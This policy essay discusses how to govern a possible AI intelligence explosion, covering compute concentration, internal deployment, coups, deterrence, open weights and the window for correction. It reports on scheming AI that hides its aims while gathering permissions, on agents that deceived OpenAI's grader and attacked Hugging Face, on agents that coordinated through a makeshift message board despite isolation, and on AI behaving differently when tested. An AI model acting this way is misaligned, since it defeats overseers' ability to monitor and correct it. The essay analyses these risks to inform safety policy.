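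The owners use many of these chips for other things, such as choosing which advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. The leading developers' share may grow quickly. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's kept tripling, they would have about 80% within five years. This calculation is only illustrative, but Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

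The best models also come from a few companies, but none has kept the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year from March 2023. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Every leader since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also calculated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026.

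### What happens inside the companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) predicted that the most advanced AI would first appear inside the companies that build it, and that some of it might never be released. Once an AI can do the work of AI researchers, it may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. The leading company would gain the most from using it this way, and selling access would help its rivals. The main control risk the paper describes is that a company might unknowingly hand its research over to a scheming AI, one that hides its aims while pursuing them. The AI could then gather resources and permissions through its ordinary work.

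So far, competition has mostly pushed companies to release their models. For *When AI starts writing itself*, Transformer interviewed researchers soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Most thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because investors reward a company for showing its best work. The lead has changed rapidly between companies since then, which supports this view. But even one release would be a large gap if AI progress became much faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that secrecy might become normal once internal AI was responsible for most of a company's progress.

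An internal system can also be more dangerous than a public product built on the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal agent may be able to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which are the permissions it would need to interfere with its successor.

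When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Internal use produces no such evidence unless the company provides it. Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules dealt with this problem as of January 2026:

- **California and New York** cover internal use and require a summary of it every quarter. But they don't define how "extensively" a company must use a system before the rules apply, and their regulators have no independent way to check the summaries.
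- **The European Union** appears to cover AI that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems made solely for scientific research, and developers judge for themselves which changes are big enough to require a new assessment.
- **A proposed US federal law**, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could be enforced only against a company that released its system to outsiders.

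Quarterly summaries would be reasonable if AI kept improving at today's pace, but at ten times that pace, each one would cover as much progress as AI now makes in two and a half years. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee a company but can get it only through oversight. The American nuclear regulator avoids this by keeping inspectors at power stations.

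Stix and colleagues suggest that companies test for scheming before they use a model internally, limit which employees can use it, and tell selected officials what it can do. Telling officials privately would partly answer Anthropic's objection to publishing the causes of its speed-up, and would inform people with the authority to act.

### Pressure on a few people, and faults that many share

A developer's leaders may know about a danger and still carry on. If a rival is seven weeks behind, a two-month pause gives up the lead. The company bears nearly all the losses from pausing, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it.

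*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects governments to face the same temptation. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the actual risk below that. The paper says that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Nobody knows what risk officials would accept, but the comparison suggests that competition could lead them to accept far more than Compton did.

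When AI development is concentrated, a bank, a hospital and a ministry may all rely on the same model, and a fault in it can affect all three at once. Using the same model for several checks can also make them less effective. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. If the reviewers are copies of one model and miss the same errors, one in ten does. The more organisations depend on a model, the more reluctant anyone will be to switch it off.

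### How a four-month lead could become 40 months

Suppose a leading developer automates its research and progresses ten times as fast as today, while a follower still reaches each level of capability four months later, the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. In four months the leader would make as much progress as it would in 40 months at today's pace, so the same lag would leave the follower ten times as far behind in capability.

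GPT-4 was the best model in August 2023. A regulator or rival trying to check a leader forty months ahead would be like someone using GPT-4 to inspect the work of the best models of December 2026.

The calculation assumes that the leader keeps up the tenfold pace for at least four months and the follower automates its own research four months after the leader does. The table shows what happens after a year if the follower does something else.

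| What the follower does | How far behind it is after a year, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Continues at today's pace | 112 |
| Becomes five times as fast on the same day as the leader speeds up | 64 |
| Becomes ten times as fast four months later | 40 |
| Copies each of the leader's advances within a month | 10 |
| Becomes ten times as fast on the same day | 4 |
| Steals the leader's newest model at the end of the year | 0 |

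As Kokotajlo's retraction implies, the lead grows only if the leader can keep rivals from sharing in its acceleration for a while. It could keep its research secret, and it could stop releasing its models so that followers could not train their own on the outputs. Staff who changed jobs could still take ideas to rivals.

A rival that stole the leader's models would catch up at first but would still have fewer chips. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a fifth as many AI researchers and would soon start to fall behind again.

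The four-month figure is uncertain. Epoch AI considered an open-weight model caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all their best models. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace. But a leader's closest rival is usually another frontier developer. If that rival is seven weeks behind, as the frequent changes of leader suggest, the gap would equal about 16 months.

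### Whether the need for chips would spread power

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that how concentrated power becomes depends on which feedback loops accelerate AI progress. If better software is enough, whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms can go ahead alone. They think power could then end up in one country, most likely the United States, or even in one company. If AI also has to design better chips, the leader needs firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If robots have to build more chip factories, the leader also needs mines, builders and power stations, so countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would probably play a large part.

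By one set of very rough estimates, the chance that software alone would produce accelerating AI progress is about 50%. Adding chip design raises it to 75%, and adding chip production raises it to 90%. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Acceleration that includes chip production, which would spread power, is therefore more likely to be possible than acceleration through software alone, which would concentrate it. But the software-only kind would come first, because software takes months to improve and chip factories take years to build.

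The argument is convincing where a supplier is hard to replace. Refusing to sell gives a country leverage if it has the only factory that can make a part, but not much if it sells copper and others do too. But spreading power among people does not necessarily make AI easier to correct. An intelligence explosion that included chip production would be slower, and more people could object to it at the start. By the end, though, robots would be running mines, factories and power stations, which an AI that had escaped control would need in order to operate without people.

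### Coups and the loss of outside checks

Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, some of whom might refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove that need. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty that persists after the government or army starts using it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking.

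The people behind such a coup might keep full control of their AI, but they would probably get rid of anyone who could notice if they were losing it. Courts can make a company hand over records, journalists can publish what an employee tells them, and a rival's engineers can point out that a safety test looks wrong. Rulers who needed AI to stay in power would have reason to silence all of these people. The rulers might also be afraid to switch off a misbehaving AI, because they would lose power without it.

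A dictator could order a shutdown without waiting for a committee. That would help if the dictator heard about the problem in time, but officials in dictatorships often hide bad news.

The power to stop AI could help someone seize control of a country. A president who stopped every developer except a favoured one would have sole access to the best remaining AI. One safeguard is to let any of several independent bodies stop a system, but require them to agree before anyone restarts it or changes whom it obeys. This would lead to more false alarms, but it would make a stop much harder to abuse.

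### Why a few developers may be easier to stop

METR spent 11 weeks investigating one company. At that rate, a single team would need just over a year to investigate five developers and more than ten years to investigate fifty. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them is reckless. If each company had an independent 10% chance of going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did would be 27% with three companies and 65% with ten.

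A secure lead can also make it easier for a developer to be cautious. A developer four months ahead could stop for three months to investigate a warning and still be in front. It might not do so, but a developer in a close race hardly has the choice.

Chips are another means of control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to enriched uranium, because they are physical objects that are hard to make and largely determine what their owner can do. They propose that sellers get a licence for each transfer of advanced chips, that inspectors check the chips' locations against records, and that chips disable themselves if someone moves them without permission.

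The main weakness of this plan is that cutting off the supply of new chips doesn't affect those already in use. The world's stock of AI computing power has been roughly tripling each year, so if production stopped today, developers would have about a third of the computing power in a year's time that they would otherwise have had. A software-only explosion might not need more than that, and stopping it would require switching off existing data centres. This is easier because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from other companies, which could cut them off. But Google competes with Anthropic as well as renting chips to it, so it could hardly be the one to decide whether to cut Anthropic off.

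Concentration helps correction most when the few organisations depend on one another. If a developer needs TSMC's chips, Amazon's data centres and a local utility's electricity, any of these companies could stop it by refusing to supply it. But if five developers operate independently, stopping one leaves four, and its customers will probably move to them.

### Open weights and the case for spreading capability

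Withdrawing a dangerous closed model can be effective only until open-weight models match its abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. If officials discover a dangerous ability in a closed model in its first month, they can have the model withdrawn and use the next few months to prepare. By the eighth month, anyone may already be able to download an equivalent model, whose safeguards users can remove.

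GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, and that each attack cost about $1,000. No government can recall GLM 5.3 because its weights are public, so Firefox's maintainers can only respond by delivering their fixes faster.

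The largest models still need expensive chips, so companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run one that proved dangerous. This would help for a limited time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should focus on making society resilient instead of trying to restrict capable AI to a few companies. They expect such restrictions to become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build. Restrictions would also make everyone's safety depend on those companies, and nobody else would be ready if a model leaked or a safety method failed. They compare reliance on one model to the years when most computers ran Windows and a single malicious program could infect huge numbers of them. They argue that if many organisations had capable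 AI, they would learn to defend themselves, and no single failure would affect them all.

Hugging Face's reliance on an open-weight model during its investigation supports this argument, which is strong for harms that society can survive and learn from, such as fraud or stolen passwords. It is much weaker if AI might become impossible to overrule, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps them closed can still release them later.

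This difference is a good reason to delay a release when the risks are unclear. It is a weaker reason to restrict a model indefinitely, because concentration can become permanent too. A company that had sole access to the best AI for ten years might gain enough influence to keep that access to itself. Giving defenders access a few months before everyone else would provide much of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want, while leaving time to discover a serious fault.

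### One project or several

Some people would go further than limiting access and merge the leading developers into a single project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others favour an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. An early precedent, the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed.

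A single project could pause without losing its lead to a domestic competitor. It would need only one set of guards to protect its models from theft, and all its safety researchers could study its best model.

But merging AI developers into one project would also combine their chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the five best-equipped developers together had roughly three times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If the merged project used all of it to build a better model, it could move faster than any of its members had. Whether the merger gave people more time would therefore depend on what the project was told to do, and a new Manhattan Project would aim to beat its rivals.

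Separate developers can learn from one another's failures, as Anthropic did after the attack on Hugging Face. A single government project would have no other developer to learn from, and the government would be inspecting itself. Anyone who gained control of the project would control all of the country's best AI, which would make a coup easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to the project mainly because of how other countries would react. China could see the project's buildings from space and would have no reason to wait for it to succeed. An international project would be less threatening, but it would require cooperation between governments that don't trust one another, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

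Common rules could achieve much of what people want from merging AI developers into a single project. Several developers could accept the same inspectors and agree that all would stop if any of them found a specified danger. None would fall behind the others by pausing, and each could still notice the others' mistakes. This seems better than a single project unless the developers are so determined to cheat that only common ownership would stop them. Governments would probably have to require the arrangement by law, since competition rules restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

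### Whether rivals' threats would restrain the leader

Inspectors in one country cannot reassure the government of another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would not let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major AI powers.

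The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference with training. If that failed, a state might openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider data centres very hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and an employee could still sabotage it.

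If this worked, a developer that ignored its own government would still face rivals with the power and motive to stop it. Those rivals could also use the threat to obtain inspections or a joint off-switch, both of which the paper recommends.

Nuclear deterrence, however, depends on knowing when the other side has attacked. A software explosion could take place in existing data centres without changing how they look from outside. Progress at Anthropic sped up about a year before the public learned of it. A foreign government might find out sooner through its spies, but it could still have to choose between attacking on suspicion and waiting until it was too late. The choice would become harder as the leader accelerated. If China stayed seven months behind while the leader moved at ten times today's pace, the gap would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace, so China would have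 a stronger motive to attack and less time to confirm its suspicions.

Sabotage could also cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent. Someone who secretly corrupts a model's training may produce a useless model, or a capable one whose aims are even harder to predict. An attack on a data centre would not destroy the developer's ideas or any copies of its models stored elsewhere. The threat of sabotage would probably work best against a huge, highly visible government project and worst against a company whose research gradually became faster. It would do nothing about competition between companies in the same country.

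The paper proposes several ways to make war less likely. States would say in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running harmless chatbots. These precautions are sensible, but they require rivals to cooperate while each is preparing to attack the other.

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to prepare to cope if another country gets ahead, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

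This conflicts with the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under which data centres must stay vulnerable and states would agree not to fortify them. Frelinger and Mueller's approach seems less likely to start a war, but some kinds of resilience would make a misaligned AI harder to stop. For example, an underground data centre with its own power supply would be safer from foreign missiles, but it would also protect an AI that had taken it over.

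## Whether the time for correction is running out

A response to a dangerous AI succeeds only if people complete it within the window for correction. This window opens when there is enough evidence to justify action and closes at the point of no return.

People partly choose when the time for correction begins, because they decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Suppose the signs of a danger build up steadily, so that a well-informed official would put its probability at 10% in January and raise that estimate by ten percentage points every three months. A government that acts at 30% would start after six months. If its response takes a year and the point of no return comes 20 months after January, it would finish with two months to spare. A government that waits for 90% would start after 24 months, four months past the point of no return.

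Governments may not act until a major disaster has happened. The head of one AI company told Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, this executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible one later.

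| | What brings it forward | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence to act | Tests of unreleased models, incident reports, thresholds agreed in advance | Company secrecy, AI that hides its misbehaviour, demands for proof |
| Point of no return | Faster research, copied weights, dependence on AI, robots that replace workers | Slower research, secure weights, hardware locks, manual backups |

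The pace of research affects both when clear evidence appears and when the point of no return arrives. If the evidence appears six months before that point at today's pace, people would have about 18 days to respond if research went ten times as fast, and a year if it went half as fast. Faster research would also bring the evidence sooner, but that doesn't help a legislature that still needs two years to pass a law.

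### Russell's two transitions

In a July 2026 interview quoted by Gardels, Russell distinguished two transitions. One is the loss of control itself, after which people no longer have a say in what happens. The other is much harder to perceive and comes earlier, when the time left before the loss of control becomes shorter than the time people need to solve the control problem, which means finding a reliable way to keep control of AI more capable than they are.

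Most of the people Russell talks to think this earlier transition has already passed. According to Gardels's headline, AI has entered the loss of control itself, but Russell describes that as still to come. Russell's account fits the events of July better, since people could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The remark is weak evidence by itself. Russell was describing conversations, not a survey, and people who seek out a prominent critic of the AI race probably worry more than most. Nobody can measure either length of time directly. Forecasts for fully automated AI research range from a couple of years to more than a decade, and nobody knows what a complete solution to the control problem would look like or how long it would take to find.

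If each new generation of models needed new safety methods because the old ones had stopped working, a solution would be getting further away as the time left to find one ran down. The UK AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 suggests this may be happening. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

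The best evidence against the claim would be a safety method that researchers developed on one generation of models and correctly predicted would work unchanged on several later ones. AI might also shorten the time needed for a solution. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. This is only one problem, but it shows that the time needed doesn't depend only on how fast human researchers work.

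Even if Russell's earlier transition has passed, control is not yet lost. Suppose a loss of control is five years away and solving the control problem would take eight. People would then run out of time three years before they had a solution. If they halved the pace of AI development without slowing safety research, they would have ten years and could finish with two to spare. The earlier transition is therefore reversible, unlike the point of no return. Once it has passed, and if the estimates are right, people will lose control before they solve the problem unless they slow AI development or do more work on control.

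### Collingridge's dilemma

Changing course early means acting on poor information, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the 1920s, and oil refineries and car makers organised their work around it. Drivers in some countries were still buying it long after doctors had established that lead harms children's brains. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

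Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the early half of this dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but researchers can learn plenty from today's models.

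That is a good argument about alignment research, but with extra time in 2023, legislators could have written reporting rules, and engineers could have designed ways to verify an international agreement. Both tasks take years, and neither requires a dangerous model to study.

Late correction can also sometimes work. After decades of using chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, manufacturers found substitutes. A developer can replace a model on its own servers much faster than a country can replace its cars. AI becomes as hard to change as leaded petrol only when many organisations depend on it, and harder still when copies have spread or the AI resists.

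Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee every mistake. A hospital following this advice might use AI to plan its staffing but keep people who can do the planning without it.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. People can't restore an ancient forest after cutting it down, so if they expect to learn more about what it is worth, they have a reason to wait, even when cutting it down now looks slightly better on average.

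The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous, and deployment gains 20 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, which is 8.

The developer could instead wait and investigate, which lowers the payoff by 4. If the AI is dangerous, the investigation reveals it with probability q, and the developer cancels the deployment. The danger then does harm only if the investigation misses it, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 100 − 4, or 4 + 10q. Waiting is better than going ahead if q is above 0.4, so it can be better even if the investigation would miss more than half of all real dangers.

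The threshold depends on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Going ahead now | Waiting | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 4 + 10q | 0.4 |
| The chance of danger is 5% | 14 | 10 + 5q | 0.8 |
| Waiting costs 6 | 8 | 2 + 10q | 0.6 |
| The investigation wrongly condemns one safe AI in ten | 8 | 2.2 + 10q | 0.58 |
| Half the time, a rival causes the same loss anyway | 8 | 4 + 5q | 0.8 |
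| People can recover, so that danger costs only 30 | 15 | 11 + 3q | Never |

If people can recover from a mistake, they may as well go ahead and deal with problems as they appear, as most software companies do. Waiting is worthwhile in the original example because the loss is large and final.

A much larger loss can make abandoning the AI better than waiting. If danger meant a loss of 1,000, going ahead now would be worth −82, so the developer would do better to abandon the AI, which is worth 0. Waiting would be worth 100q − 86, so it would be better than abandoning the AI only if the investigation could catch more than 86% of real dangers. Someone who believes that the loss would be enormous and that the tests are poor should therefore prefer abandoning the AI to waiting.

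This assumes that people learn something while they wait. If a developer stopped work for a year and studied nothing, q would be close to zero and the year would be wasted. Amodei makes a similar point when he asks what people would do with the extra time. The example also treats q as known, but nobody knows how often today's investigations would catch a misaligned AI that was trying to pass them.

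### Whether people get only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. They argue that no investigation can fully test whether researchers' methods will work the first time an AI could overpower humanity, because researchers can test them only beforehand, while a failure would still leave people alive to learn from it. In their view, the methods must work on that first try. Yudkowsky has said that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks they will have neither.

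To show why earlier tests might mislead, they imagine someone testing a colleague as a possible dictator by letting him play dictator in one town. The colleague knows that the townspeople are watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Almost by definition, nobody gets to try again if an AI that can overpower everyone does so. The disputed part of the argument is how much people can learn beforehand. Engineers can test a parachute with a dummy because a dummy falls the same way a person does, so the first human jump is critical but not very uncertain. But an AI might behave differently in a test if it could tell the test from a real opportunity.

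Critics answer that there will be many AI systems between today's and one that could take over. In the comparison, the colleague would run a town, then a province, and only later a country, with real power each time. He would have to hide his intentions perfectly throughout, even while he was still making mistakes in everything else. The agents that tried to deceive OpenAI's grader in July left plenty of evidence, which is what we would expect if misaligned AI misbehaves before it can do so without being caught.

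The reply is that correcting visible failures leaves the ones nobody has seen, and that monitoring is tested hardest only when an AI could succeed in taking control. Repeated attempts at correction help if they resemble each other, but they help much less if the AI's chance of success is different in the last one.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Models trained to follow instructions using only questions in English also followed instructions in programming and in other languages. The essay suggests that AI about as capable as people might therefore remain trustworthy when given more freedom than it had in training, and could then work on aligning more capable systems. The experiments are encouraging because they show that a model understands what following an instruction means in a new setting, but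 they don't test whether it would follow an instruction that conflicted with something it was strongly trained to achieve.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, makes the dispute more precise by asking which AI could take over. He ties the "first critical try" to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and distinguishes four forms of it:

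- One AI could take over alone.
- A group of AIs could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to coordinate.
- Many AIs could disempower people by seizing power at about the same time, without coordinating.
- They could do the same over a much longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people might avoid the first of these by never letting a single AI get into that position, and that this is worth working towards. The others are harder to avoid if superhuman AI works throughout the economy. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take coordination among AIs seriously. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had assigned the agents to work in isolation from one another, but the agents set up a makeshift message board.

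The fourth form, a gradual loss of control, hardly resembles a single attempt. If AIs gained power over 20 years, people could observe the early failures and respond to them, although they might have less power to do so each year. The claim that humanity gets one attempt is therefore strongest if a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than its rivals, and weaker if the loss is gradual. One success would also not be enough, because every later AI able to take over would have to be safe too.

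A reviewer for Lawfare points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. That is the period when people could use any extra time.

### Who called for a slowdown, and on what terms

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

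The signers disagreed about whether slowing would be wise, but someone can reasonably want the option to slow down without wanting to use it now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing might do more harm than good but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the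 danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime.

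*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that three rivals soon supported Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with pacing AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the plan with his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to admitting evaluators, which would help verify a slowdown but would not itself slow development.

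The US government refused to slow down. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the end of September on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

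In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for the pace of AI development in general. The essay also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline is close to what the players in RAND's simulated crisis found they lacked, and the two governments can set it up without agreeing on anything else.

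The British government sounded more alarmed than the American one. In *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Woollacott (2026) reported on 1 December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He relied on the AI Security Institute's letter, in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it but stressed that it was highly uncertain. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a compact on AI at its summit in November 2027, but he admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

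According to the institute's figures, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If the doubling time stays at five months, AI will be able to complete tasks more than five times as long by the time the leaders meet.

### Visibility, pacing and preparation

Chan and colleagues propose three groups of measures that governments could set up before an intelligence explosion and activate as evidence emerges. Each group would help governments respond in time.

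Governments and auditors would get evidence sooner if companies reported standard measures to them, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes and how the companies divide spending among human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help to show whether a shortage of computing power will hold back an explosion. Outsiders could also test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as some American bank supervisors work inside banks. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements to the companies whose AI is most capable of doing AI research.

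Pacing would delay the point of no return. Governments could require adequate monitoring before a company expanded its automated research, or limit how much its models' capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else. This would be much less disruptive than withdrawing a model from all its users, and would cover the internal research that the order against Fable 5 did not affect.

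A limit on capability would be hard to write. A company can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, and developers could design models to score badly on whichever tests the law used. A limit on the computing power a company devotes to automated research would be easier to check. Better software would gradually weaken that limit, though, so inspectors would probably need both limits.

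Preparation would shorten the response. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and careful use of AI to speed up government work. They also want stronger defences against biological attack and ways for citizens to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Many of these measures would be useful even if AI progress never accelerated. Governments could also encourage alignment research with tax incentives, prizes or access to chips, which would shorten the time needed to find a solution, the other half of Russell's comparison.

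### Objections

**Rivals may not stop.** A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, just as a company may. TimesLIVE reports that the Trump administration rejected a slowdown because it might let China close the gap. Amodei's plan calls for an extra year or two, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months. If American companies stood still, they could lose their lead within a year.

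They might have longer than that, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Chip controls might also slow Chinese developers down, but they make agreement harder. China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It seems possible for one country to slow down for a few months without an agreement, but a slowdown of a year or two probably requires one, along with a way to verify compliance.

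**Companies or governments could abuse the power to slow AI.** Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks suspects the leading companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Mowshowitz instead argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set a good example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

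Suspicion about companies' motives is a good reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. A general limit on how fast AI may improve is harder to abuse than an order against a named company, because it restricts the fastest developer most. Exempting companies well behind the frontier would answer much of Sacks's objection.

**Delaying advanced AI could lead to preventable deaths.** Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about six million more deaths.

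That is a huge loss of life, though small beside human extinction. If we count only people now alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. This doesn't justify an indefinite delay, because a second year would have to reduce the risk by as much again, and a year in which nobody improved safety might not reduce it at all. Slowing the most dangerous research while continuing to use existing AI in medicine would cause far fewer deaths than stopping everything.

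**Repeated warnings may become less credible.** Less than a decade after Turing's 1951 warning, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar one (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 passes safely, many people will conclude that the danger was never real.

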